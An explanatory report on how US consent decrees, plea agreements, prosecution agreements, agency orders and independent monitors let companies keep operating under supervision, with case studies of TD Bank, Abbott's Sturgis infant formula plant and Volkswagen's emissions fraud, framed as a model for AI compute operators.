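# Consent decrees and independent monitors as conditions for continued operation, and their use for AI compute operators

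## How a company can keep operating under outside supervision

When a company breaks the law in the United States, a court or a government agency can sometimes let it keep operating under conditions, and can require an outsider, called a monitor, to check that it meets them. The conditions come in four main legal forms: a consent decree, a guilty plea followed by probation, an agreement with prosecutors, and an order from a regulatory agency. All four can contain much the same promises, but they differ in who can enforce them and how.

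These arrangements exist because the two obvious penalties, closure and fines, both work badly. Closing a business hurts people who had no part in its offense, including customers who have nowhere else to buy. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose prosecution in 2002 cost thousands of innocent workers their jobs. Since then, the Justice Department has increasingly turned to agreements that avoid a conviction, according to the *Harvard Law Review* comment *United States v. Fokker Services B.V.* A fine spares most bystanders, but once the company has paid it, nobody checks whether the conduct has stopped. A compute operator, a company that runs large data centers for training or using AI models, would present the same problem if many customers relied on its machines.

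TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024, came under several of these forms of supervision at once. From January 2018 to April 2024, it left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, out of its automated system for spotting suspicious payments, according to the Department of Justice's official case page, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes unit, had earlier found that poorly trained staff missed a Ponzi scheme that ran through the bank in 2008 and 2009. The bank agreed to about $1.8 billion in criminal penalties and stayed open. It also agreed to five years' probation, a monitor for three years under its deal with the Justice Department, and a monitor for four years under its deal with FinCEN, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024).

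### Consent decrees

A consent decree is a court order whose terms the parties negotiated, usually before the lawsuit was filed. When the government sued Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, over children's privacy in February 2019, it filed a 17-page proposed order with the complaint, and the court entered the order a month later. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining consent decree*, treats that order as typical. The company had to obey the children's privacy law in future, delete data from the accounts of under-13s, pay $5.7 million and keep compliance records for ten years. The government could demand sworn reports and interview staff. The duties also passed to anyone who later took over the business.

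A judge must approve a consent decree but has limited room to refuse it. In antitrust cases, the Tunney Act of 1974 requires the Justice Department to publish a proposed decree at least 60 days before it takes effect and to answer public comments. The judge then decides whether the decree is in the public interest. The federal appeals court in Washington reads that test narrowly, as Judge Srinivasan explained in *United States of America v. Fokker Services B.V.* (2016). A judge may not reject a decree merely because other remedies look better, but need not approve one that makes "a mockery of judicial power".

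A company that breaks a consent decree has disobeyed a court, which is more serious than breaching an ordinary contract. The court still has the case, so it can hold the company in contempt and fine it or otherwise press it until it complies. The judge's demands can be detailed, as they were for New York City's correction department, a public body under the same kind of order. In December 2023 the court set out what the department had to do to "purge" its contempt over the city's jails. The first item, as the Nunez Monitoring Team reported, was to give the manager responsible for carrying out the court's orders enough authority and resources to do the job. The government can also bring a new case, as it did in August 2024 when it accused TikTok of breaching the record-keeping duties in the 2019 order.

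Rijo notes that since *United States v. Armour* (1971), courts have looked for a consent decree's meaning "within its four corners" because the text records a compromise in which neither side got everything it wanted. A judge will enforce what the company agreed to in writing, but a duty that the government intended and left out probably can't be enforced.

### Changing or ending a decree

Early decrees had no end date. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division started including one only in 1979, usually limiting decrees to ten years. In 2018 it began working to end nearly 1,300 old judgments that it thought no longer protected competition.

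A company that wants to end a consent decree early or change its terms must ask the judge under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule allows relief when the party has already satisfied the judgment, when the judgment rests on an earlier one that a court has since reversed, or when applying it in future is "no longer equitable". Disputes usually concern the last ground, and the leading case on it is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992).

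Officials in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, settled a suit over a jail built in 1848 with a 1979 decree that required them to build a new one. The plan for 309 single cells relied on a forecast that the number of male prisoners would fall from 245 to 226. The number rose instead, and in 1989, with construction still under way, the sheriff asked permission to put two men in each of 197 cells. The district court refused, relying on *United States v. Swift*, a 1932 case about meatpackers in which the Supreme Court had required proof of "grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions".

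The U.S. Supreme Court held that the earlier test for changing a consent decree was too strict for decrees that reform public institutions, and replaced it with a two-step test. The party that wants the change must first prove a significant change in the facts or the law, and it is not enough that the decree is "no longer convenient to live with". New facts can qualify if they make compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing it as written would harm the public interest. The court then decides whether the proposed revision suits the changed circumstances and goes no further than they require.

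Whether a court grants relief from a decree depends heavily on what the party expected when it signed. A party doesn't have to foresee every emergency, but one that saw a change coming and agreed anyway has a heavy burden. It must convince the court that it signed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply and should still have relief. The Supreme Court sent the jail case back partly to find out whether the officials had foreseen the crowding. A company that signs a decree while planning to double in size would have trouble later citing that growth as grounds for relief.

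It is less clear how far companies can rely on the *Rufo* test. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found that lower courts disagreed over whether the test applied to antitrust decrees or only to decrees involving public institutions. When the U.S. Supreme Court restated the test in *Horne v. Flores* (2009), it again stressed concerns specific to public bodies, such as a federal court dictating how a state spends its budget.

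### Guilty pleas with probation

When a company pleads guilty, the judge convicts it and then sentences it. The judge can accept the plea agreement, reject it, or wait for a report from the probation office before deciding. Even then, Srinivasan pointed out, judges may not refuse a plea just because they disagree with the prosecutor about the public interest. But the court decides the sentence, and probation is a sentence, so the judge sets its conditions, can change them, and supervises the company through a probation officer. If the company breaks a condition, the judge can extend the term, tighten the conditions, or revoke probation and sentence the company again. Because a company cannot go to prison, the new sentence can only consist of financial penalties and further restrictions.

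A plea agreement can require a company to have a monitor. Under the Department of Justice's *TD Bank N.A. plea agreement* (2025), the bank's obligations last until five years after the charge is filed or the monitor is hired, whichever comes later, so a slow search for a monitor does not shorten the supervision.

The drawback is the conviction itself, which can set off the very harm to bystanders that everyone hoped to avoid.

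### Agreements with prosecutors

Prosecutors can resolve a case without a conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement or a non-prosecution agreement. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge and drop it at the end of the term if the company has kept its promises. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file nothing in court, and the parties keep the document. Both usually last one to three years and include a statement of facts that the company admits. If the company breaks the agreement, prosecutors can use those admissions to take it to court. In an October 2026 non-prosecution agreement, Extreme Networks agreed to pay about $976,000 over sales of networking equipment and services to a Russian weapons manufacturer (Morrison Foerster, *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement*, 2026).

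A judge is involved only when there is a charge, because the two sides then ask the court to pause the trial deadline. The Speedy Trial Act requires a trial to start within seventy days of the charge, and pausing that period requires "the approval of the court". Without a pause, prosecutors would lose the threat of trial after ten weeks, and the company would have little reason to behave.

The issue in *Fokker Services* was how much power that phrase confers. Fokker, a Dutch aerospace company, reported in 2010 that it might have broken American sanctions on Iran, Sudan and Burma. Its own investigation found 1,147 illegal transactions that brought in about $21 million in revenue. Prosecutors offered an 18-month deferred prosecution agreement with $21 million in fines and penalties. In February 2015 the district judge refused to suspend the speedy-trial deadline, objecting that prosecutors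 had charged no individuals, had asked for no monitor and had set a fine no larger than the revenue. No federal court had previously refused such a request.

The appeals court overruled the judge in April 2016. Srinivasan wrote that charging decisions belong to the executive branch and include the choice of terms in a deferred prosecution agreement. A judge may check that the agreement is meant to let the company show good conduct and not to evade the seventy-day limit, and can perhaps also reject illegal or unethical terms, but may not refuse an agreement because it is lenient. According to the opinion, prosecutors alone monitor compliance afterwards, and companies that break the conditions "face no court-ordered repercussions". Clifford Chance, the company's own law firm, reports in *United States v. Fokker Services B.V.* (2016) that the district court dismissed the charge on June 10, 2016.

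A consent decree is stronger than a deferred prosecution agreement mainly because only the decree lets a judge hold the company to its terms. If prosecutors lose interest in a deferred prosecution agreement, or a new administration is more sympathetic to the company, no judge can step in. The difference is somewhat smaller in practice, since a judge overseeing a decree also tends to wait for the government to complain. The threat of prosecution is also serious while prosecutors mean it, because a company that has already admitted the facts has little left to argue at trial.

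### Agency orders

Many regulators can settle a case without going to court. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer protection and competition, accepts a consent agreement provisionally, publishes it for 30 days of comment and then finalizes, modifies or withdraws it. In May 2026 it proposed orders against Cox Media Group over an advertising service marketed as using AI to listen in on people. It finalized them in August, and they run for 20 years. The Commission can reopen its own orders if the law, the facts or the public interest requires it. It seeks civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation when a company breaches an order, Rijo reports. Total payments can be much larger. Google agreed to pay $22.5 million in 2012 for breaching an order less than a year old, and Facebook later paid $5 billion for violating a 2012 order.

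Bank regulators go further into daily business because their examiners already oversee the bank. An order from the OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, required TD Bank's board to form a compliance committee that meets at least quarterly and to submit a remedial plan within 120 days. The bank needed the examiner's written statement of no objection to that plan. According to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*, it also could not open a branch or enter a new market without the agency's approval. Restricting a company's expansion while letting it keep operating is useful where closure would do too much damage.

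### What a monitor does

Any of the four forms can include a monitor. In 2008 it emerged that John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, stood to earn between $28 million and $52 million from an eighteen-month monitorship (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors; Congress Remains Skeptical*, 2008). The Justice Department responded with a memorandum of nine principles for choosing and using monitors (Morford, *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, 2008), and has revised its procedures several times since. It has also been moving away from monitors, and since March 2026 it has not required them for companies that report themselves and cooperate fully (Debevoise, *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026).

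When the Department's Criminal Division still wants a monitor, the company proposes three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) requires each candidate to certify that they have no ties to the company and have not worked for it in the past two years. The company must also promise not to hire the monitor for two years after the monitorship ends. Prosecutors interview the candidates and send a recommendation to a standing committee that includes an ethics official. The parties aim to finish within 60 business days. Monitors need not be lawyers, and Morford suggested that accountants or technical and scientific experts might suit some cases better. The Department of Justice's *Monitor Selection Policy* for federal prosecutors' offices does not cover monitors appointed by judges, who follow their own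 procedures.

The monitor then writes a work plan and a budget and begins the review. Gibson Dunn's *Compliance Monitors* (2021) lists the usual tools: inspecting documents, watching operations on site, interviewing employees and testing whether the company's procedures work as written. In the firm's sample timetable, the initial report is due 180 days after the start, and the company has a further 60 days to object to recommendations it considers impractical. More rounds of review follow. At the end, the monitor decides whether to certify that the compliance program meets the agreed standard. The government can usually extend the monitorship if the company has fallen short, or end it early if it is no longer needed.

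A monitor can make recommendations but cannot order the company to follow them. A company that rejects a recommendation must explain why to the government, which can count the refusal against it. Under the Department of Justice's 2010 *Additional Guidance on the Use of Monitors in DPAs and NPAs*, the company may propose an alternative, and the company and the monitor can take a dispute to the Department. Morford advised monitors to report new wrongdoing directly to the government, without telling the company, if it endangers public health or safety or involves senior management.

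The company pays for all this, sometimes tens of millions of dollars, but the monitor's duty is to carry out the agreement or court order and to report on it honestly to both sides, usually in confidence. The monitor is not the company's employee or lawyer, has no duty to its shareholders, and is not the government's agent. Under Galeotti's 2025 rules, the government caps the monitor's hourly rates and approves the budget before each phase, and all three parties meet at least twice a year. This protects the company from an inflated bill, but it also means that a monitor who finds something unexpected may have to ask for more money before following it up.

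A compliance consultant may do similar work with far less independence, because the company chooses and retains the consultant. The job title is a less reliable guide to an outsider's role than who chose them and who receives their reports. Morford noted that some agreements use "consultant" for what is really a monitor, and the Department of Justice's principles for civil settlements count "trustees" and "auditors" as monitors if their job is to check compliance. The difference between consultants and monitors matters because prosecutors now consider whether consultants that a company has already hired make a monitor unnecessary. If they decide so, the government may have to rely on the company's account of what the consultants found.

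## Abbott's infant formula plant: reopening under an FDA consent decree

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long used consent decrees to make companies repair unsafe factories without cutting off products that patients need. In 2022 it used one to reopen a plant in Sturgis, Michigan, where Abbott Laboratories makes Similac and other powdered infant formula. The plant is the largest of its kind in the country, according to *Abbott agrees to settlement over closure of largest baby formula plant* (Chapman, 2026). ProPublica reported in April 2025 that the plant was making about 20% of the nation's formula when it shut down.

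### The contamination and the shortage

*Cronobacter sakazakii* is a common bacterium that survives in dry food and can cause deadly blood infections or meningitis in young babies. Abbott found *Cronobacter* in finished formula from its Sturgis plant in August 2019 and June 2020, and caught both batches before they reached customers. The batches had passed through different dryers and filling lines, so the bacteria may have spread through the plant in more than one way, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2022).

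FDA inspectors found standing water near a dryer in September 2021, and Abbott promised corrections. When the inspectors returned on January 31, 2022, they found water on several levels of a tower where a dryer was processing formula. Their tests found the bacterium on several surfaces, including the cover of a hopper that feeds scoops into the containers. Abbott's own records listed 310 leaks and other water problems in areas meant to stay dry, about one every two and a half days since the start of 2020. The dryers also had cracks and pits in which bacteria could persist.

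On February 17, 2022, the FDA warned parents not to use certain powdered formulas from Abbott's Sturgis plant, and the company recalled them and stopped production there. Early reports said that several babies had been hospitalized with *Cronobacter* infections after drinking formula from the plant, and that two had died. The FDA never established that the formula caused any of the illnesses, and Abbott has argued in court that no tainted formula left the plant, Law360 reports. The government did not need to prove a link to win an injunction, because federal law treats food as adulterated if a company makes it in insanitary conditions that may have contaminated it.

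Pandemic supply problems and stockpiling had already reduced stocks before the recall. Shops had nearly 80% of their usual range of formula in stock in the week ending May 8, according to the data the FDA considered most complete, though some other data firms reported lower figures. Families bought 13% more formula by volume in April than in the month before the recall because rival makers had raised their output, according to the White House's *FDA Provides New Updates on Activities to Mitigate Infant Formula Supply Challenges* (2022). But supplies varied from place to place, and few substitutes existed for the specialty products that some sick children need. ProPublica reported that nearly half of the parents in one survey of mainly low-income families had resorted to unsafe practices, such as watering down formula. President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act to increase production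 and had Defense Department aircraft bring in formula from abroad.

On May 16, 2022, the Justice Department sued Abbott and three of its managers on the FDA's behalf and filed a consent decree they had already agreed to. The complaint asked the court to stop all food production at the plant until the FDA was satisfied. The decree allowed the plant to reopen in stages, and a federal judge approved it, according to HBW Insight's *Preliminary Remediation Begins On Restarting Formula Production At Abbott Nutrition Plant*.

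Abbott restarted the plant on June 4 (Taylor, 2022), but stopped again after a storm flooded part of the site on June 13. It resumed on July 1 with EleCare, a formula for children with severe food allergies, and restarted Similac only in late August, six months after the first halt. Abbott had estimated that new formula would take six to eight weeks to reach shelves, so families still had to wait after production resumed.

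### What Abbott had to do before restarting

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2022) covers only powdered products made at Sturgis. It divides them into two groups and sets easier conditions for the group patients needed most.

The first group was specialty formula for babies with inherited metabolic disorders, low birth weight or other unusual medical needs, along with similar products for older patients. Abbott could restart these once it had hired an independent expert, shown that its equipment dried fully after washing, cleaned the production areas and tested them for bacteria. The FDA had to receive the expert's report on this work before production began, but the decree did not require the agency to approve it first. Abbott's quality staff had to certify each lot to the FDA before shipping it. The decree also required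 Abbott to schedule production, where feasible, to minimize the risk of market disruption.

The decree also covered powder that Abbott had already made at Sturgis and had not recalled. Abbott could distribute this stock until fifteen business days after specialty production began, and then had to destroy whatever was left. Some of the formula supplied in the first weeks could therefore have been made before the plant was repaired.

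The conditions for standard formula, the second group, were much stricter. Abbott needed four written plans, covering sanitation, swabbing the building, testing the product and training staff. The expert had to review them and rewrite them where necessary. The expert also had to review every record of *Cronobacter* or *Salmonella* at the plant since September 2019, and the faults inspectors listed in the FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2022).

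After a full inspection of the site, the expert had to certify in writing that Abbott had corrected each fault and that the plant complied with the law. The FDA then had twenty business days, which it could extend by another twenty, to accept the four plans or explain its objections. If the FDA did not respond, Abbott could not treat the plans as accepted. If it objected, Abbott had to revise and resubmit them until the FDA accepted them in writing.

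### Who the expert was

The expert needed the training and experience to judge whether the plant was safe, and could have no personal or financial ties to Abbott or the three managers. But the decree made an exception for "other consulting or testing work for Abbott Nutrition", the company's formula business, so a firm that already earned money from Abbott, or hoped to, could qualify. The Justice Department's 2025 rules for monitors in criminal cases would exclude a firm with such recent ties.

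Abbott also chose the expert. It had to give the FDA the expert's name and qualifications within two days of hiring, but the decree gave the agency no role in the selection. Abbott could dismiss the expert if it told the FDA within five days and hired a replacement immediately.

The expert still counted as a monitor because the FDA received the reports and certifications at the same time as Abbott, so the company could not soften them first. But the expert was appointed more like a compliance consultant, because Abbott picked the firm, IEH Laboratories and Consulting Group, as lawyers for its shareholders note in their brief, *Lead Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval* (Gilden, Speirs, Miller and colleagues, 2026).

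### Supervision after the restart

A positive test for *Cronobacter* or *Salmonella* in the product stops production automatically. Abbott may finish the batch in progress, but must then throw away the affected product, find the source and clean the equipment. It must send the FDA the test result within 24 hours and cannot restart without the agency's written permission. Abbott runs these tests itself, so the rule depends on the company sampling honestly.

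The FDA can also order Abbott to stop all production of powdered formula, begin a recall within 24 hours, or destroy its stock. It can do so if it decides, based on an inspection, a sample, an audit or "any other information", that Abbott has broken the decree or the law, or needs to do more to comply. Abbott normally has ten business days to object in writing, and the FDA must explain why if it stands by the order. If the agency declares a significant public health concern, Abbott must obey immediately.

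Abbott can challenge any such order before the judge, but must comply while the case is pending. The judge reviews only the written record the FDA had when it made the decision, and can overturn the decision only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", a lenient standard that agencies usually meet. An agency normally has to persuade someone else before it can close a factory, but Abbott agreed in advance that the FDA could close the plant before any challenge was decided.

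An independent auditor had to inspect the plant within six months of the full restart, then at least every six months for a year, and then annually for three years. The auditor's report goes to Abbott and the FDA within seven business days. Abbott has ten days to correct any violation, and the auditor then tells the FDA whether it did. The FDA can demand more audits, and its own inspectors can arrive unannounced, take samples and copy records. The decree allows the expert to serve as the auditor too, which saves time, but the auditor may then be checking procedures it wrote or approved.

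Abbott must pay $30,000 for each day it breaches the decree, up to $5 million a year. A single continuous violation would reach that cap in 167 days, and further delay that year would add nothing to the bill. Abbott also pays for the FDA's time, at a 2022 rate of $105.46 an hour for an inspector. Abbott (2022) told investors on the day of the filing that it did not expect the decree's expenses to have a material effect on its results. The threat of a halt is therefore far more serious for the company than the daily payments. The government can also bring contempt proceedings, and if it wins, Abbott must cover the government's legal costs.

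The decree binds three managers by name: Lori Randall, who oversaw quality for Abbott's formula business worldwide; TJ Hathaway, the site director; and Keenan Gale, the plant's director of quality. A court can hold them personally in contempt for a breach, so they have their own reasons to object if the company neglects its obligations. The decree did not force them out of their jobs. By late 2023 the plant had a different site director, but Gale was still at Sturgis with the title "Sturgis Consent Decree Quality Assurance Director", according to the FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* (2024).

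### Whether the decree is still in force

The decree has no end date. Abbott can ask for release no sooner than sixty months after it resumed production with the FDA's written agreement to its plans. If the FDA judges that the company complied continuously during that period, Abbott may petition the court and the government will not oppose it. Abbott restarted production of standard formula in late August 2022, so it can petition in August 2027 at the earliest. The FDA could make Abbott wait longer if it decides that later violations interrupted the company's compliance.

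The decree is therefore almost certainly still in force in December 2026. A judge could have ended it sooner, but there is no sign of that, and Gilden and colleagues still treated it as in force in March 2026. Under the settlement they proposed, Abbott would keep the sanitation, swabbing and testing plans until the end of 2028, even if the decree ended first. Abbott would also spend $40 million on the plant over five years.

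### Inspections and complaints since 2022

An FDA inspection that ended in December 2022, seven months after the decree, found six occasions on which workers had cleaned up a leak without taking the required swabs for bacteria. Inspectors also saw what looked like insects and dust near equipment. The FDA issued a citation, but there is no public sign that it ordered a halt or collected the daily payments. Abbott says it has dealt with all the findings.

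Later inspections went better. FDA Data MCP, a third-party copy of the agency's inspection records, lists visits that ended in June, October and December 2023, May 2024 and April 2025, all marked "No Action Indicated". Formula plants are normally inspected far less often. ProPublica counted ten completed inspections between the decree and April 2025, while Abbott counted twelve.

Current and former employees at the plant told ProPublica that some leaks went unrepaired, that colleagues skipped swabs, and that supervisors pressed them to work faster and retaliated against people who complained. One employee complained to the FDA in February 2025. Workers also said that in May 2024 someone used cardboard from a trash bin to funnel coconut oil into a tank. Abbott admitted that cardboard was used but denied that it came from the trash, and said that the formula was later pasteurized and passed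 extra tests. The company denied retaliating and called the workers' claims "untrue or misleading".

The cardboard incident happened during an FDA inspection that ended without any action, so even frequent inspections can apparently miss what workers see. However, Abbott reports in *An Update on Our Sturgis Facility and a Misleading ProPublica Story* (2025) that the FDA spent 19 days at the plant in spring 2025, partly to investigate the workers' allegations, and issued no written observations. Abbott also says that Michigan's agriculture department investigated a similar complaint and found nothing.

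IEH's findings might settle some of this, but neither IEH nor Abbott gave ProPublica the latest audit. In an interview he gave at Abbott's request, IEH co-founder Mansour Samadpour said that past audits had raised concerns about staff not following procedures and that the 2025 audit had not. He did not describe those concerns. Parents whose children drink the formula cannot read the reports.

The decree covers only the Sturgis plant, so similar faults at another plant do not breach it. In March 2024 FDA inspectors found persistent leaks and weak controls against *Cronobacter* at Abbott's plant in Casa Grande, Arizona, according to Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*. Abbott also recalled some liquid Similac from its plant in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2022 because the bottles did not seal properly. That recall was unrelated to the bacteria at Sturgis.

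### The investigations

The decree governed future production and left open whether anyone should be punished for past conduct. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation in 2023. *Baby formula maker Abbott Labs to pay nearly $385 million* (Lynch, 2026) reports that prosecutors sought felony charges with the support of Tysen Duva, the head of the department's Criminal Division, but more senior officials blocked the case. A department spokesperson said that charges would have been "heavy-handed" and that the department did not believe in "regulation by prosecution", according to *Trump Admin Stopped Criminal Charges Against Abbott Nutrition for Infant Formula Illnesses* (Henderson, 2026).

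The government instead sought money from Abbott through a whistleblower lawsuit, which it joined in November 2025. It alleged that Abbott had knowingly sold public nutrition and health programs formula made in unsafe conditions. Abbott settled in September 2026 for $384,999,040, according to the Department of Justice's *Abbott Agrees to Pay Over $384M to Settle Allegations* (2026). The settlement covers the Sturgis and Casa Grande plants from 2018 to 2022. *Sturgis baby formula factory agrees to pay $385 million settlement* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that Abbott admitted no fault and that three whistleblowers will share $69 million. The settlement is 77 times the most Abbott could owe in a year for breaching the decree.

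### Other FDA decrees that kept products flowing

Most FDA consent decrees follow a similar pattern. The company stops production, an outside expert certifies the repairs, the agency agrees to a restart, and several years of audits follow. Exceptions keep some products available, and can be narrow or cover most of a factory's output. For drugs, the FDA considers a product medically necessary if it treats or prevents a serious condition and has no adequate substitute.

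Abbott had signed such a decree once before, over its medical diagnostic tests. In November 1999 it agreed to pay $100 million and withdraw 125 types of test kits from the American market, according to Moran's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, a ruling in one of the shareholder suits that followed. Other Abbott tests stayed on sale, and the company could keep distributing 64 devices until January 2000.

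Genzyme's 2010 decree shows that the FDA may let a company keep operating a plant during repairs when patients have almost no alternative. A virus had halted production in 2009 at Genzyme's Boston plant, which made Cerezyme and Fabrazyme, drugs for two rare inherited diseases. The FDA let Genzyme continue making both while it repaired the plant, but required it to move vial filling elsewhere by set deadlines. Genzyme paid $175 million and hired an outside firm, the Quantic Group, to oversee the work. The decree also called for another five years of audits after the repairs. Fabrazyme patients in the United States returned to full doses only in 2012, after a new plant opened.

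Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, got much less leeway in 2012 because the FDA had found that it submitted false data. Its consent decree, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, barred several of its plants from supplying the American market until outside experts had checked them and the FDA agreed. The company's other plants kept shipping. Like Abbott's decree, it named individuals as well as the company, including an executive hired to run quality. The FDA later extended the decree to two more plants. When it added one of them in 2014, it said it might relax the ban for any drug that fell into shortage. In April 2023, the agency was still using the decree to hold back batches from a plant in Mohali, by then owned by Sun Pharma.

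Philips Respironics makes breathing machines for people with sleep apnea and other conditions. In 2021 it began recalling millions of them because foam inside could break down and be inhaled. Under its April 2024 consent decree, it could not sell new sleep and breathing machines in the United States until it met conditions that included reviews by independent experts and approval from the FDA. Philips expected this to take several years. To protect existing patients, the decree let it keep servicing their machines and supplying masks and spare parts, but new patients had to buy from competitors.

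### Did the shortage weaken the FDA's hand?

Patrick Stone, a former FDA inspector who is now a consultant, called the agency "weak" and "scared" and told ProPublica that it should have been much tougher after the December 2022 inspection. The terms of the decree lend some support to this view. Abbott made no upfront payment in 2022, although it had paid $100 million in 1999 and Genzyme had paid $175 million in 2010. Abbott also chose its own expert, who could do other work for the company. The government was also under pressure to get formula back on the shelves, and Attorney General Merrick Garland began his statement in *Justice Department Files Complaint And Proposed Consent Decree* by promising more formula.

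There is less reason to call the conditions for reopening weak. The FDA had to approve the plans for standard formula in writing, and Similac production did not resume until late August, months after the worst of the shortage. Abbott says it made 41% less formula at Sturgis in 2024 than in 2021. It also says it has hired 300 more people and spent $60 million on upgrades. It tests 180 samples of 42 grams from each batch for *Cronobacter*, where federal guidelines call for 30 samples of 10 grams, so it checks about 25 times as much powder. No public evidence shows that contaminated formula has left the plant since it reopened.

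The shortage probably reduced what Abbott had to pay more than it lowered the safety standards for reopening. It also made specialty formula available sooner and on easier terms, which was reasonable for children who could not safely drink anything else. It is less certain whether the plant is now as safe as it should be, because the most detailed evidence is in audits that are not public.

A bigger problem is that the FDA holds almost every power in the decree, so the decree offers protection only to the extent that the agency is willing to use those powers. In early 2025 the administration cut 3,500 FDA jobs, though officials said that inspections would not suffer. It also put a lawyer who had once defended Abbott in charge of the division that regulates formula. Ordering another long halt would also be painful while so many families rely on one factory. The threat of a halt becomes more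 believable as other manufacturers gain the capacity to replace what Sturgis makes, but a decree that binds only Abbott can do little to increase that capacity.

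## Volkswagen: a monitor after the diesel emissions fraud

Volkswagen kept selling cars in the United States after pleading guilty in 2017 to an emissions fraud that had lasted about nine years. Like Abbott, it had to accept outside oversight, but its overseer had a harder task. FDA inspectors could swab a surface at Sturgis and trust the result. Volkswagen had built cars that detected the official emissions test and met the limits only while it ran, so a passing result was weak evidence of what a car emitted on the road.

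### The fraud

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel car for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, were coming into force. According to the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, supervisors realized they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy. Engineers instead wrote software, which the law calls a defeat device, to detect when the car was being tested. In the laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. When the software recognized that pattern, it kept emissions within the limits. On the road it cut back the pollution controls, and emissions sometimes reached 35 times the American standard.

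Some engineers objected in late 2006, and a supervisor told them, in effect, to carry on and not get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. They made the software better at detecting tests by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since cars are not steered when tested on rollers. Volkswagen added this feature to existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

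Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between test and road emissions by driving the cars on roads. Their study reached Volkswagen in March 2014 and found emissions up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year, until an employee defied instructions in August 2015 and revealed that the cars behaved differently during tests. As the company prepared to admit the fraud, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents. Several had taken remarks by an in-house lawyer as advice to do so. The software was in about 585,000 cars sold in the United States, including Audis and diesel Porsche Cayennes.

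### Two settlements, one overseer

Volkswagen settled the federal criminal and civil cases together in January 2017. In the criminal case, it pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, and agreed to a $2.8 billion fine and three years' probation. The minimum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $17.1 billion, but prosecutors took about 20% off for cooperation and credited the $11 billion it had already agreed to pay to car owners and a pollution fund.

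The plea agreement also required Volkswagen to keep improving its compliance program and to hire a monitor for three years. The judge could enforce the compliance program because it was a condition of probation, but the agreement expressly excluded the monitor from those conditions. If Volkswagen had obstructed the monitor, prosecutors alone would have decided whether to declare a breach and bring new charges.

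The monitor had to judge whether the program could prevent and detect fraud and environmental violations, and whether top managers were committed to it. The agreement did not require a new investigation of the original fraud. To understand what had gone wrong, the monitor had to rely as far as possible on information Volkswagen provided.

On the civil side, Volkswagen agreed to three federal consent decrees. The first two dealt with the cars already on the road. The third, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Partial Consent Decree* (2017), imposed a civil penalty of $1.45 billion and changed how the company developed new cars. Volkswagen had to separate the staff who ran certification tests from those who designed cars. It also had to adopt rules for developing engine software, specify which managers were responsible for compliance with American environmental law, and run a whistleblower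 system. An independent compliance auditor would check every year for three years whether Volkswagen was meeting these requirements. California obtained a similar decree.

Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, took both posts in June 2017. Under both settlements, Volkswagen proposed three candidates and the government chose one. Combining the posts partly filled the gap in the plea agreement, because Volkswagen now had to give Thompson access under a court order as well as under its deal with prosecutors.

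Thompson needed a large team. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and B&D Team Complete*, one law firm alone supplied more than 20 lawyers and staff over the three years, some part-time. Volkswagen paid for the audit on terms it agreed on with Thompson. The Justice Department could ask to see the contract, but the decree's pay clause set no cap like the one prosecutors now put on monitors' hourly rates.

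Thompson's reports as monitor are confidential. He submitted them in March 2018, February 2019 and November 2019, according to Volkswagen's *Independent monitor*. The plea agreement justified this confidentiality on the grounds that publication could reveal business information and discourage cooperation. His yearly reports as auditor, by contrast, had to appear on a public website in English and German. Volkswagen could black out business secrets and some personal information, but not emissions test methods or results. Outsiders could therefore learn whether the company had carried out the duties listed in the decree, but they could not read Thompson's formal assessment of its top managers.

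Neither post covered Porsche, although Porsche belonged to the group and had sold cars with the illegal software. The plea agreement excluded Porsche and its American subsidiary by name, without giving a reason. One possible reason is that Audi, which Thompson did oversee, had developed the Cayenne's diesel engine. The consent decree gave Porsche its own list of similar duties, which the auditor's role did not cover, and made Volkswagen jointly liable for carrying them out.

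### Testing the cars and testing the procedures

Thompson's job was mainly to test procedures, using a monitor's usual methods. He did not have to examine every part of the business, and he could rely on the company's own audits if he trusted their quality. The settlement assigned direct checks on cars to Volkswagen and an outside testing firm.

The consent decree required Volkswagen to fit cars with portable measuring equipment and drive them in real-world conditions. Volkswagen sorted its cars into groups for certification, and for each model year from 2017 to 2019 it had to test a third of these groups, using one car picked at random from production for each. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could choose the groups. An independent firm also had to test two cars per model year on American public roads, using its own methods.

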